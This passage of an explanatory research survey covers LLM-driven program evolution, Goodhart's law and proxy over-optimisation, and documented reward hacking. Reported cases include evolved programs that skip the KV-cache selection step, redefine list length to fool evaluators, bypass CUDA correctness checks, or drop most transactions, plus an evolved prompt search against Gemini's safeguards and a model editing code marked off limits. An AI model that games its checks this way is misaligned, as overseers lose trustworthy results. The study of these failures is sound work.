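| Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin | By hand | about 82% |
| Andre, Bennett and Koza | Genetic programming | about 82% |
| Juillé and Pollack | Evolving rules and tests together | about 86% |
| Wolz and de Oliveira | Evolutionary search | about 89% |

The runs that stalled at block expansion could have looked finished, but the same set of 2¹²⁸ rules contained one that was right 89% of the time, and it may contain better rules that nobody has found.

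### AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested LLM-driven program evolution on 67 problems. In most of them, the goal is to find a mathematical object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity, such as the triangle-free graph with the most edges.

AlphaEvolve could evolve programs that print such an object directly, but each new program requires a slow and expensive call to a language model. For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues therefore had it evolve programs that search for the object. Each program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and gets the score of the best object it finds. One call to the language model can then lead to millions of quick tests.

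A new program can also start from the best object found so far and try to improve on it. Programs that explore widely tend to do well early in a run, while those that make small adjustments tend to do well later. The final result may come from a chain of specialised programs, none of which could have produced it alone.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several, but fell short on some. It did best when the score was smooth enough to improve gradually. Georgiev and colleagues say that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods. They think its main advantage is that it can work on many problems with little expert supervision, because each took a few hours at most to set up, on average.

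They also varied the number of parallel threads on one problem, finding the best constant in an inequality. Runs with 20 threads beat the previous record much sooner than runs with two, but made more calls to the language model in total. The results were noisy but consistent with the theory that parallel evaluation saves time without reducing total work.

A more capable language model usually proposed better programs. On the same inequality, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but it cost roughly a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. Running the cheap model many times was therefore the least expensive way to beat the record, for a few dollars in total. On a harder geometric problem, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

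Using only the best models sometimes worked worse than occasionally mixing in a cheaper, weaker one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model produces worse ideas on average but adds variety. If so, the benefit is similar to that of islands or novelty search.

### What "best known" means

A system that matches the best known result has done as well as earlier researchers, and one that improves on it has shown that the old record wasn't the optimum. Neither outcome shows how far the system's result is from the optimum. That requires a proof that nothing can score above a certain value, which evolutionary searches of this kind don't produce.

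Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, studied a family of problems where such limits exist. The task is to place as many ones as possible in a grid of zeros without any three rows and three columns having ones in all nine places where they cross. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, on 51 grid sizes.

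Mathematicians knew the exact maximum for seven of these sizes, and OpenEvolve reached it for four of them. For the other 44 sizes they knew only an upper limit. OpenEvolve reached that limit in three cases, which proves that those grids are optimal. One of them, the 12 × 22 grid, has 132 ones, exactly half its cells. In the remaining 41 cases the best grid falls short of the upper limit, so a better grid may exist or the limit may be too high.

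Bhan and colleagues ran the search in phases of 100 iterations and stopped when it either reached the upper limit or went through a whole phase without improving. The three failed runs on grids with known answers therefore stalled below the optimum. If nobody had known the answers, these results would have looked just like the 41 open cases.

### How much of the gain comes from evolution?

A system that asks a language model for thousands of programs and keeps the best one will find good programs even if nothing evolves. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared program evolution with two simpler methods:

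- **Independent sampling** asks the model for many programs from scratch and keeps the best.
- **Sequential sampling** generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully and asks for more. It repeats this a few times.

In sequential sampling, new programs can inherit ideas from earlier ones, but high-scoring programs are no more likely to become parents than low-scoring ones. The method therefore has variation and inheritance but almost no selection.

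Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Because AlphaEvolve isn't publicly available, they ran an open-source system called ShinkaEvolve instead. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Some of the results were:

| Problem | Better scores are | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
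|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The last problem is to find how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size in eleven-dimensional space. AlphaEvolve's result is far better than the others, but it probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice in its prompts, so the table can't show how much of its lead came from evolution. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because each run was expensive, so a lucky or unlucky run could change the count.

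Expert hints alone can make a large difference. ShinkaEvolve was tested on circle packing, which asks for 26 circles in a square with the largest possible total radius. It reached its published record in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. A comparison in which only one method gets hints can therefore make that method look better than it is.

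The uncertainty inequality shows that methods can agree on an answer that isn't the best. All four methods stopped at 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 with the same budget. So 0.3521 may be the best score within the original search space, but it isn't the best for the problem. Human experts define that space, and the systems in the comparison don't change it.

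Noisy scores can also cancel the benefit of searching. In another test, the methods designed programs that combine several language-model calls to solve competition mathematics problems. Each program was scored on only three passes through the questions, so the searches tended to choose programs that had scored well by luck, much as the robot trial favoured the lunging controller. On new questions, all the chosen programs did worse than a simple hand-made method that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer.

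*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often give independent sampling too small a budget. Studies usually allow evolutionary search and independent sampling the same number of programs. But an evolved program uses more tokens, because the system has to show the language model earlier programs each time, and these get longer as the run continues. In the paper's tests, an evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. A budget of 30 million tokens would allow about 1,300 evolved programs at 23,000 tokens each, or 6,000 independent samples at 5,000.

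A reanalysis of 600 runs, covering three evolutionary systems and five tasks, compared evolution with sampling at equal token budgets and excluded programs that exploited flaws in the scoring. Evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. Evolution led by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible.

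Oved and colleagues say this is because editing a good program keeps leading to better ones on the Heilbronn problem, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is nearly as good and uses far fewer tokens. Gideoni and colleagues' results partly support this, since independent sampling was also weakest on their version of the Heilbronn problem. But sequential sampling matched AlphaEvolve there, so much of the advantage may come from building on earlier programs, with or without selecting the best.

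Both studies used small budgets by the standards of large AI developers, and the comparison by tokens probably underestimates what evolution can do with a larger budget. When Oved and colleagues doubled the number of independent samples for the last time, the best score rose by 0% to 3.6%, depending on the task. The evolutionary runs were still improving at that point, and the comparison had used only about a fifth of the programs logged in those runs.

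## What happens to the intended goal as selection on an imperfect measure gets stronger?

When the fitness measure is only a proxy, stronger selection can give the designers more of what they want, give them no benefit, or leave them worse off than when they started, depending on how the proxy differs from their goal. The general warning is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

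### Choosing the best of N candidates

Suppose that each candidate has a true value, which is what the designers care about, and that the measure adds an error to it:

score = true value + error

The designers draw N candidates at random and keep the one with the highest score. Evolution repeats this selection many times, but one round is enough to show the effect of the error.

Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the highest score among 1,000 candidates averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of the winning score, 2.3, is true value and the other half is error.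 With a million candidates, the winner's score averages 6.9 and its true value averages 3.4.

The true value keeps rising, but the shortfall also grows, from 2.3 to 3.4. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this shortfall in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It occurs even when the errors average zero over all the candidates, because selection favors candidates with high errors. If three candidates have the same true value, the highest of their scores exceeds it by 0.85 on average.

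Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each score towards the average according to how unreliable it is. In this example, the correction halves every score. The designers then know what to expect, but they still choose the same candidate. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. A score of 4 whose error has variance 1 shrinks to 2, while a score of 3.5 whose error has variance ¼ shrinks only to 2.8, so the second candidate is the better choice.

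As with the delivery robot, repeated trials reduce random error but do not correct a flaw in the measure itself.

### Rare but enormous errors

Now suppose that the error is usually small and occasionally huge. It exceeds 1 for one candidate in 100, 10 for one in 10,000, and 100 for one in a million. (The exact rule is that the error exceeds x with probability 0.01/x², for any x from 0.1 upwards.) Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, because the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. The approximate averages for the winner are:

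| Candidates | Score with normal error | True value with normal error | Score with heavy-tailed error | True value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 18 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 177 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed error, the true value of the highest-scoring candidate peaks at a little over 2 when there are one or two hundred candidates. It then falls back towards zero, the average of all candidates. The highest-scoring candidate out of a million scores 177 but is barely better than one picked at random.

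This happens because a high true value does little to help a candidate reach a very high score. To score above 100, a candidate with a true value of 3 needs an error above 97, which is only 6% more likely than the error above 100 that an average candidate needs. True value matters much more when errors are normally distributed. To score above 6, a candidate with a true value of 3 then needs an error above 3, which is over a million times as likely as the error above 6 that an average candidate needs.

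Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of candidates above a score threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit. When both tails are heavy, selection stays useful as long as true value has the heavier tail, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025).

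A software loophole resembles heavy-tailed error more than normal error. Most programs never trigger it, so it doesn't affect their scores, but the rare program that does may get a score unrelated to its quality. An algorithm with elitism would then keep that program permanently.

Many scores have a maximum, such as 100% of tests passed, so the error can't grow forever. But selection can still lower the true value. Suppose one program in a million passes every test by doing the task and one in a thousand does so by exploiting a bug. About 99.9% of the programs with perfect scores exploit the bug, and a larger search finds more of both kinds in the same proportion. Programs often exploit a bug instead of doing the task, and a winner that does this is worse than the average candidate.

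Keeping a system close to its starting point doesn't reliably protect the intended goal either. Developers who train language models on human feedback often penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's behaviour and the original's. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error in the score is heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence. It behaves like the original nearly all the time, but in rare cases does something that gets an enormous score.

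### What the measure leaves out

Chance error is only one way for a proxy to fail. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law:

- **Regressional:** selecting for high scores also selects for high errors, as in the best-of-N example.
- **Extremal:** score and goal go together among ordinary candidates but come apart at extreme scores.
- **Causal:** score and goal are correlated, but raising the score does nothing for the goal.
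- **Adversarial:** an agent deliberately manipulates the measure.

Extremal failure can follow from a small bonus that looks reasonable. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 point for each delivery, which takes 100 seconds, and 0.02 points for each second it spends at the loading bay. Among ordinary robots, those that deliver more also load more, so the bonus seems harmless. But a robot that never leaves the bay earns 2 points every 100 seconds, twice the reward for a delivery. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that when a means to the goal is rewarded even slightly, the best-scoring strategy can be to pursue the means instead of the goal.

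A proxy can also fail because it omits something that the search can trade away. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a recommender system whose designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose no quantity can fall below zero, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

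| Each measured quantity | Each unmeasured quantity | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises with every row of the table, while the true total rises to 20 and then falls below its starting value. The example includes no chance error, and the designers want both of the measured quantities.

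Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a search converges, every unmeasured quantity ends at its minimum. They also give conditions under which optimizing any fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually drives the true value below any chosen level, whichever search method the designers use. Roughly, each further increase in a quantity must add less value or take more resources than the last, and an unmeasured quantity must be able to fall far enough.

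### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if the proxy and the true measure rank even one pair of strategies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot must either clean or skip each room with certainty, because ignoring one room worth 1 point is never enough to reverse a ranking.

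That changes if the robot can act at random. Compare two strategies:

- Clean only the attic. The proxy is 1 and the true value is 1.
- Clean the kitchen, and also the attic with probability 90%. The proxy is 0.9 and the true value is 1.9.

Random strategies make it possible to trade a small amount of anything the proxy counts for a large amount of something it ignores. The proxy then ranks the worse strategy first. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all strategies are allowed, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank strategies exactly as the true measure does and trivial ones that give every strategy the same score. Considering only strategies with nearly the highest proxy score doesn't remove the problem.

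Non-trivial unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of strategies. A cap on program length makes the set of deterministic programs finite, so such a proxy could in principle exist for evolved programs. But this result gives designers no way to find the proxy without knowing the true measure, and the proxy may be far too coarse to guide a search.

The standard is also stricter than most designers need, because one reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if no search would ever find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition. The proxy must first correlate with the true measure for a reference strategy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a worse true result than the reference strategy does. The recommender system meets this definition of hacking because its true total falls from 16 to 14.1.

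### Measured curves

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation date from the GPT-3 era and appear in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers studied reward models, which are neural networks that learn from comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, optimised responses against the proxies, and checked those responses with the gold model.

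The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves fitted these formulas:

- best of N: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Larger proxy models have a smaller β, the constant that produces the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

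According to the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. But d grows very slowly with N. If the score peaked at 1,000 candidates, it would return to its starting level at about 50 billion. Reinforcement learning increases d much faster because each step builds on the last. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a score that peaked after 1,000 steps would return to its starting level after about 2,700. Evolution also builds on earlier gains, so it is probably closer to reinforcement learning in this respect.

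These results don't fit the simplest theory, in which the true value should keep rising under stronger selection if the error is independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails, so they suggest that the error isn't independent of the true value. In their example, candidates with true values between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get exact scores. The errors average zero at every true value, but very high scores come almost entirely from the first group. The expected true value therefore stays below 1 however strict the selection.

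Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when a normal error is correlated with a normal true value. Let a be the variance of the true value, b that of the error, and c their covariance. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

points of true value. Equal and independent variances give one half. They assume that a is greater than b, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of true value, even though both distributions are normal.

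They also find that the correlation between score and true value among the top candidates is a poor warning sign. In the normal case with a > b, this correlation goes to zero as the selection threshold rises, yet the true value keeps increasing. In another of their examples, a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where the true value is lowest, and selection drives the true value to its minimum.

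*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Performance on the intended goal can therefore decline even without an explicit score to exploit.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a proxy can support if it learned from M comparisons. Their theory assumes normally distributed rewards and comparisons chosen in advance. The largest achievable gain then grows roughly as

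√min(log M, K)

where K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes log M, more optimisation can't raise this limit, and the developers need more data. For best-of-N selection, K is about log N − 1, so the number of candidates should grow no faster than in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula that deals with data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well. Returns diminish quickly in either case, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The gold standard was again a model, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between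 that model and what people want.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a far more capable optimiser, one that knows its environment and finds the strategy with the highest proxy score. The paper argues that optimising a fixed proxy that judges only outcomes tends to end in catastrophe. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and does no harm, but a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images could rearrange the world into something of no use to anyone. To rule this out, the designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what they want.

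The argument applies to full convergence, because an evolutionary search that reached the global optimum of such a proxy would find this strategy. It depends on nearly all outcomes being close to worthless, so that maximising the wrong thing almost always ends badly. That is plausible for a system that can reshape the world, but much less so for a program that can only return a list of numbers. Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

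### When is it better to stop early?

Incomplete convergence can therefore give a better result than full convergence. In the recommender example, raising the proxy by the last 1%, from 14 to 14.1, reduces the true total from 16 to 14.1. This is typical of smooth trade-offs, because near the proxy's maximum, shifting resources hardly changes the proxy but still changes whatever the proxy leaves out.

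With an exact measure, stopping early has no such benefit. In the grid problems OpenEvolve worked on, the score is the goal, and a search that stops early only risks a worse grid. The same is true of any measure that ranks all candidates as the designers would. A full search can be justified even with an inexact measure if the error is independent and light-tailed. In the normal example, stopping at 1,000 candidates instead of a million reduces the selected candidate's true value from 3.4 to 2.3.

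Stopping early also depends on the search finding good strategies before bad ones that score highly. If one program in 100 exploits a bug and one in 100,000 does the task well, most searches will find the bug first, and stopping early then returns a program that exploits it. A stalled search is not necessarily safe either, because premature convergence does not favour strategies that the designers would like, and a population stuck at a local optimum may be stuck on an exploit.

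To choose the stopping point, developers need other evidence about the true value, such as a careful human review of 20 versions saved during the run. This review is also an imperfect measure, but picking the best of 20 is weak selection. If the saved versions are equally good and the review's errors are normally distributed, the top-scoring version is overrated by an average of 1.9 standard deviations of that error, compared with 4.9 if it were picked from a million.

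Changing the proxy can work better than stopping. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, designers can keep gaining if they repeatedly switch the proxy to the quantities that currently matter most, provided the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than they can react. Gao and colleagues estimate that replacing one reward model with k successive ones, each trained on fresh data, would raise the final gold score by βd log k if the constants stay the same each time. This reduces the loss that β measures, but not the ordinary loss from chance error.

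Developers can also run the full search and then decline to take the winner. A quantiliser, which Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to full optimisation, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of candidates. For a pick from the top 1% of a million candidates, the expected true values are:

| Type of error | Best of a million | Random pick from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.4 | 1.9 |
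| Heavy-tailed | 0.03 | 2.3 |

If the measure's error is heavy-tailed, picking at random from the top 1% is far better than picking the highest scorer, because most of the top 1% scored well through true value and only the very highest scores come from huge errors. But the random pick gives up nearly half the true value if the error is normal. Developers seldom know which kind of error they have, since the largest errors are too rare to show up in a small sample.

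## Do evolved AI systems exploit loopholes in their fitness measure?

Evolved AI systems do exploit loopholes in their fitness measure, and the researchers who run them describe this as a routine problem. An evolutionary search keeps and breeds from whatever scores well, including a useless program that gets a high score through a gap in the scoring code. Exploits can arise by accident, as one described below did when a language model left out a few characters of code.

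### Two older cases

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected many early examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, researchers used GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, to fix a program for sorting lists of numbers. The fitness measure checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the check because it contained no numbers that could be out of order.

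In another case, Charles Ofria was evolving computer programs that copy themselves and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Speeds in the main population rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. Speeds rose again, because some programs now copied fast only part of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test and speeding up afterwards.

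### Loopholes in LLM-driven program evolution

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache. With long prompts, the cache can take up more memory than the model. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that decide which tokens to keep. The fitness measure was how well a model handled long texts after a program discarded 83% of the cache.

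In two of four runs, the winning program scored 95.6 on the full test, which required it to discard 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with its whole cache. Poudel and colleagues were suspicious and checked which tokens the two programs kept. Both kept all of them. The original code moved the k most important tokens to the end of a list and returned the last k. The language model had dropped the instruction that selects the last k, so the programs returned the entire list, and the evaluator never checked its length. With the instruction restored, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

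A program that throws away most of the cache can hardly beat one that keeps everything, so doing nothing was close to the best possible strategy under the measure as written. A perfect search would also have ended there.

In a later, longer run, the leading program at iteration 1,073 was genuine and scored 90.7. By iteration 1,264, the search had dropped that program, and an exploit with the same missing instruction had taken the lead with 95.6. The language model had made this edit in code that the researchers had marked as off limits. OpenEvolve, the search software they used, did not mention the markers to the language model or reject edits outside them.

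Sometimes people outside the project find the exploit. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a system from Sakana AI that evolves CUDA kernels, small programs that run a neural network's calculations on Nvidia chips. The fitness measure was running time, and a kernel counted as correct if its output matched that of the standard version within a tolerance. The system's kernels were reportedly at least as fast as the standard version on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and speedups of over 50 times on a few. Outside users who ran the published kernels soon found that some were slower than claimed. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The speedups in the original report are therefore unreliable.

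In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who ran over 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve in three months. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but it can write programs that feed it false information. One user reported that a program had defined its own type of list and redefined its length, so that an evaluator checking the length would get whatever number the program supplied.

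Bäuerle and colleagues describe reward hacking as a frequent failure, but their evidence comes from interviews and message logs, so it doesn't give a rate. One of the mathematicians said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, it was often "cheating". The programs could run to over 1,000 lines, so the mathematicians judged whether an experiment was making real progress mainly from the score chart, the objects the programs had constructed and pictures of those objects.

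Their study also shows why loopholes are hard to avoid. One user wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes as possible. The search made little progress because a plain count gives no credit for coming close. The user asked about giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but pointed out that in this kind of problem the 99% case is very different from the 100% case. The AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could explore incomplete solutions but still rank complete ones first. Partial credit helps the search improve, but it also rewards constructions that don't solve the problem. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve customers, warns that a search may break a rule if doing so raises the rest of the score by more than the penalty.

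In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect misuse. The search tried about 2,500 designs, and the error on its own validation data fell sharply early on. Part of this drop was probably luck, because a probe's score depends on its random starting weights and the search kept probes that scored well by chance. The evolved probes improved less on separate test data than the validation scores suggested, but the search still closed about half the gap between the initial design and the best probe performance.

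The other problem was an exploit in a separate search, in which AlphaEvolve looked for prompts that could get past Gemini's safeguards. The fitness measure counted a missing response as a success. AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, which then returned no response. Kramár and colleagues changed the measure to count a missing response as a failure. They write that such surprises were common.

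### Wider searches find rarer loopholes

The most informative data on how often a search finds an exploit come from a study that set out to measure something else. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, asked how to divide a fixed budget between running a search many times and running it for longer. They compared three search methods:

- OpenEvolve, which uses islands and an archive
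- EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for selecting parents
- AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes

GPT-5 mini wrote the programs for all three methods. Each method ran 40 times on each of five tasks, and each run lasted 200 iterations with one new program per iteration. Oved and colleagues used the logs to calculate the expected best score for every combination of runs and iterations.

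Three of the tasks came from computer systems: scheduling requests to language models (PRISM), planning cheap data transfers (Cloudcast) and ordering database transactions. The other two were circle packing and the Heilbronn triangle problem. Each cell shows the expected best score from one full-length run and then from 40, and higher is better throughout:

| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
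|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 26.254 → 26.256 | 26.240 → 26.256 | 26.285 → 26.788 |
| Cloudcast (× 1,000) | 1.19 → 1.82 | 1.33 → 1.52 | 1.50 → 1.59 |
| Transactions | 4,255 → 4,386 | 4,229 → 4,973 | 4,766 → 21,277 |
| Circle packing | 2.6141 → 2.6360 | 2.5472 → 2.6234 | 2.6137 → 2.6358 |
| Heilbronn | 0.02955 → 0.03523 | 0.02931 → 0.03388 | 0.03039 → 0.03498 |

The ranking of the three methods depends on how many times each is run. On Cloudcast, EvoX is last with one run and first with 40. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve leads with one run, but EvoX leads with 40. Many papers report a single run of each method, so the winner they report could easily be wrong. When Oved and colleagues resampled their runs 2,000 times, the ranking became reliable only after the searches had used a large part of the budget.

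Longer runs often stopped producing better results. With the full budget on the three systems tasks, AdaEvolve reached its best result after 40 iterations on transactions and 83 on Cloudcast, and EvoX reached its best after 60 on PRISM. The other six combinations of method and task took between 134 and 171. The best way to divide a small budget varied even more. With a tenth of the budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Nobody yet knows how to predict the best division without doing all the runs first.

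AdaEvolve's 21,277 on the transactions task is over four times any earlier result. The task is to order 100 database transactions so that they finish as quickly as possible, for each of three workloads. The score is 1,000,000 / (1 + total time). The evaluator checks that a schedule is a valid ordering of the transactions it contains, but not that it contains all of them. The best program from each method was:

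| Search method | Score | Total time | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction per workload and ignored the other 99. OpenEvolve's program finished two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third. The ranking with 40 runs therefore orders the programs by how much work they left out.

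The exploit probably distorts the other results for this task. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found it. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, so AdaEvolve's lead with a single run comes entirely from those two, and without them it would be last. AdaEvolve may also appear to peak at 40 iterations only because the exploit had appeared by then.

Even this search may not have found the best loophole. An empty schedule takes no time and contains no invalid ordering, just as GenProg's empty list had nothing out of order and so passed as sorted. If the evaluator accepts an empty schedule, that schedule scores 1,000,000.

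**Why more runs find more exploits.** If each run has a probability q of finding an exploit, the chance that at least one of k independent runs finds it is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Two of the 40 runs found the exploit, which suggests that q, the chance that a single run finds it, is about 5%. At that rate, the chance that at least one run finds it is 14% with three runs, 40% with ten and over 99% with 100. The estimate is rough, since two in 40 is compatible with a q anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%. But a study with the usual one to three runs would probably have missed the exploit. Developers who keep only the best result across runs would select the exploit whenever even one run finds it, because it outscores every program that doesn't exploit a loophole.

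A wider search is also more likely to find rare legitimate solutions. EvoX's best Cloudcast score rose by half when the number of runs increased from one to 40, on a task where the evaluator screened out invalid programs. More runs therefore help if the best legitimate programs outscore the exploits, and do harm otherwise.

An exploit needs to appear only once in a run for selection to spread it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) uses settings typical of these systems. Each of five islands holds at most five programs, and with probability 70% the system picks a parent from the top fifth by score. If each island ranks its own programs, its top fifth is a single program, so an exploit that ranks first immediately becomes the parent of 70% of the island's new programs. After every 50 new programs, the system copies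 each island's top programs to neighbouring islands, so the exploit can soon reach all five.

Their own task was to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. The total area of the circles can't exceed 1, so the radii can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. When nothing screened out exploits, the stronger of the two language models they tested produced programs with recorded scores of over ten billion.

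### An experiment in which evolution avoided a loophole

An evolution strategy (ES) merges its copies into one central model instead of keeping the best one, so an exploit found by one copy has only a limited effect. Qiu and colleagues tested whether this makes reward hacking less likely. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to give short answers. The reward was

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

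It doesn't check whether the answer is right. For the question "3 + 5", any single symbol earns the same reward as 8.

They compared the ES with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In most settings, GRPO also had the usual penalty, with weight β, for diverging from the original model. The ES had no such penalty. Its population was 30, GRPO's groups were the same size, and each setting had four runs of 1,000 iterations. The averages and standard deviations were:

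| Method | Reward | Divergence from original model | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
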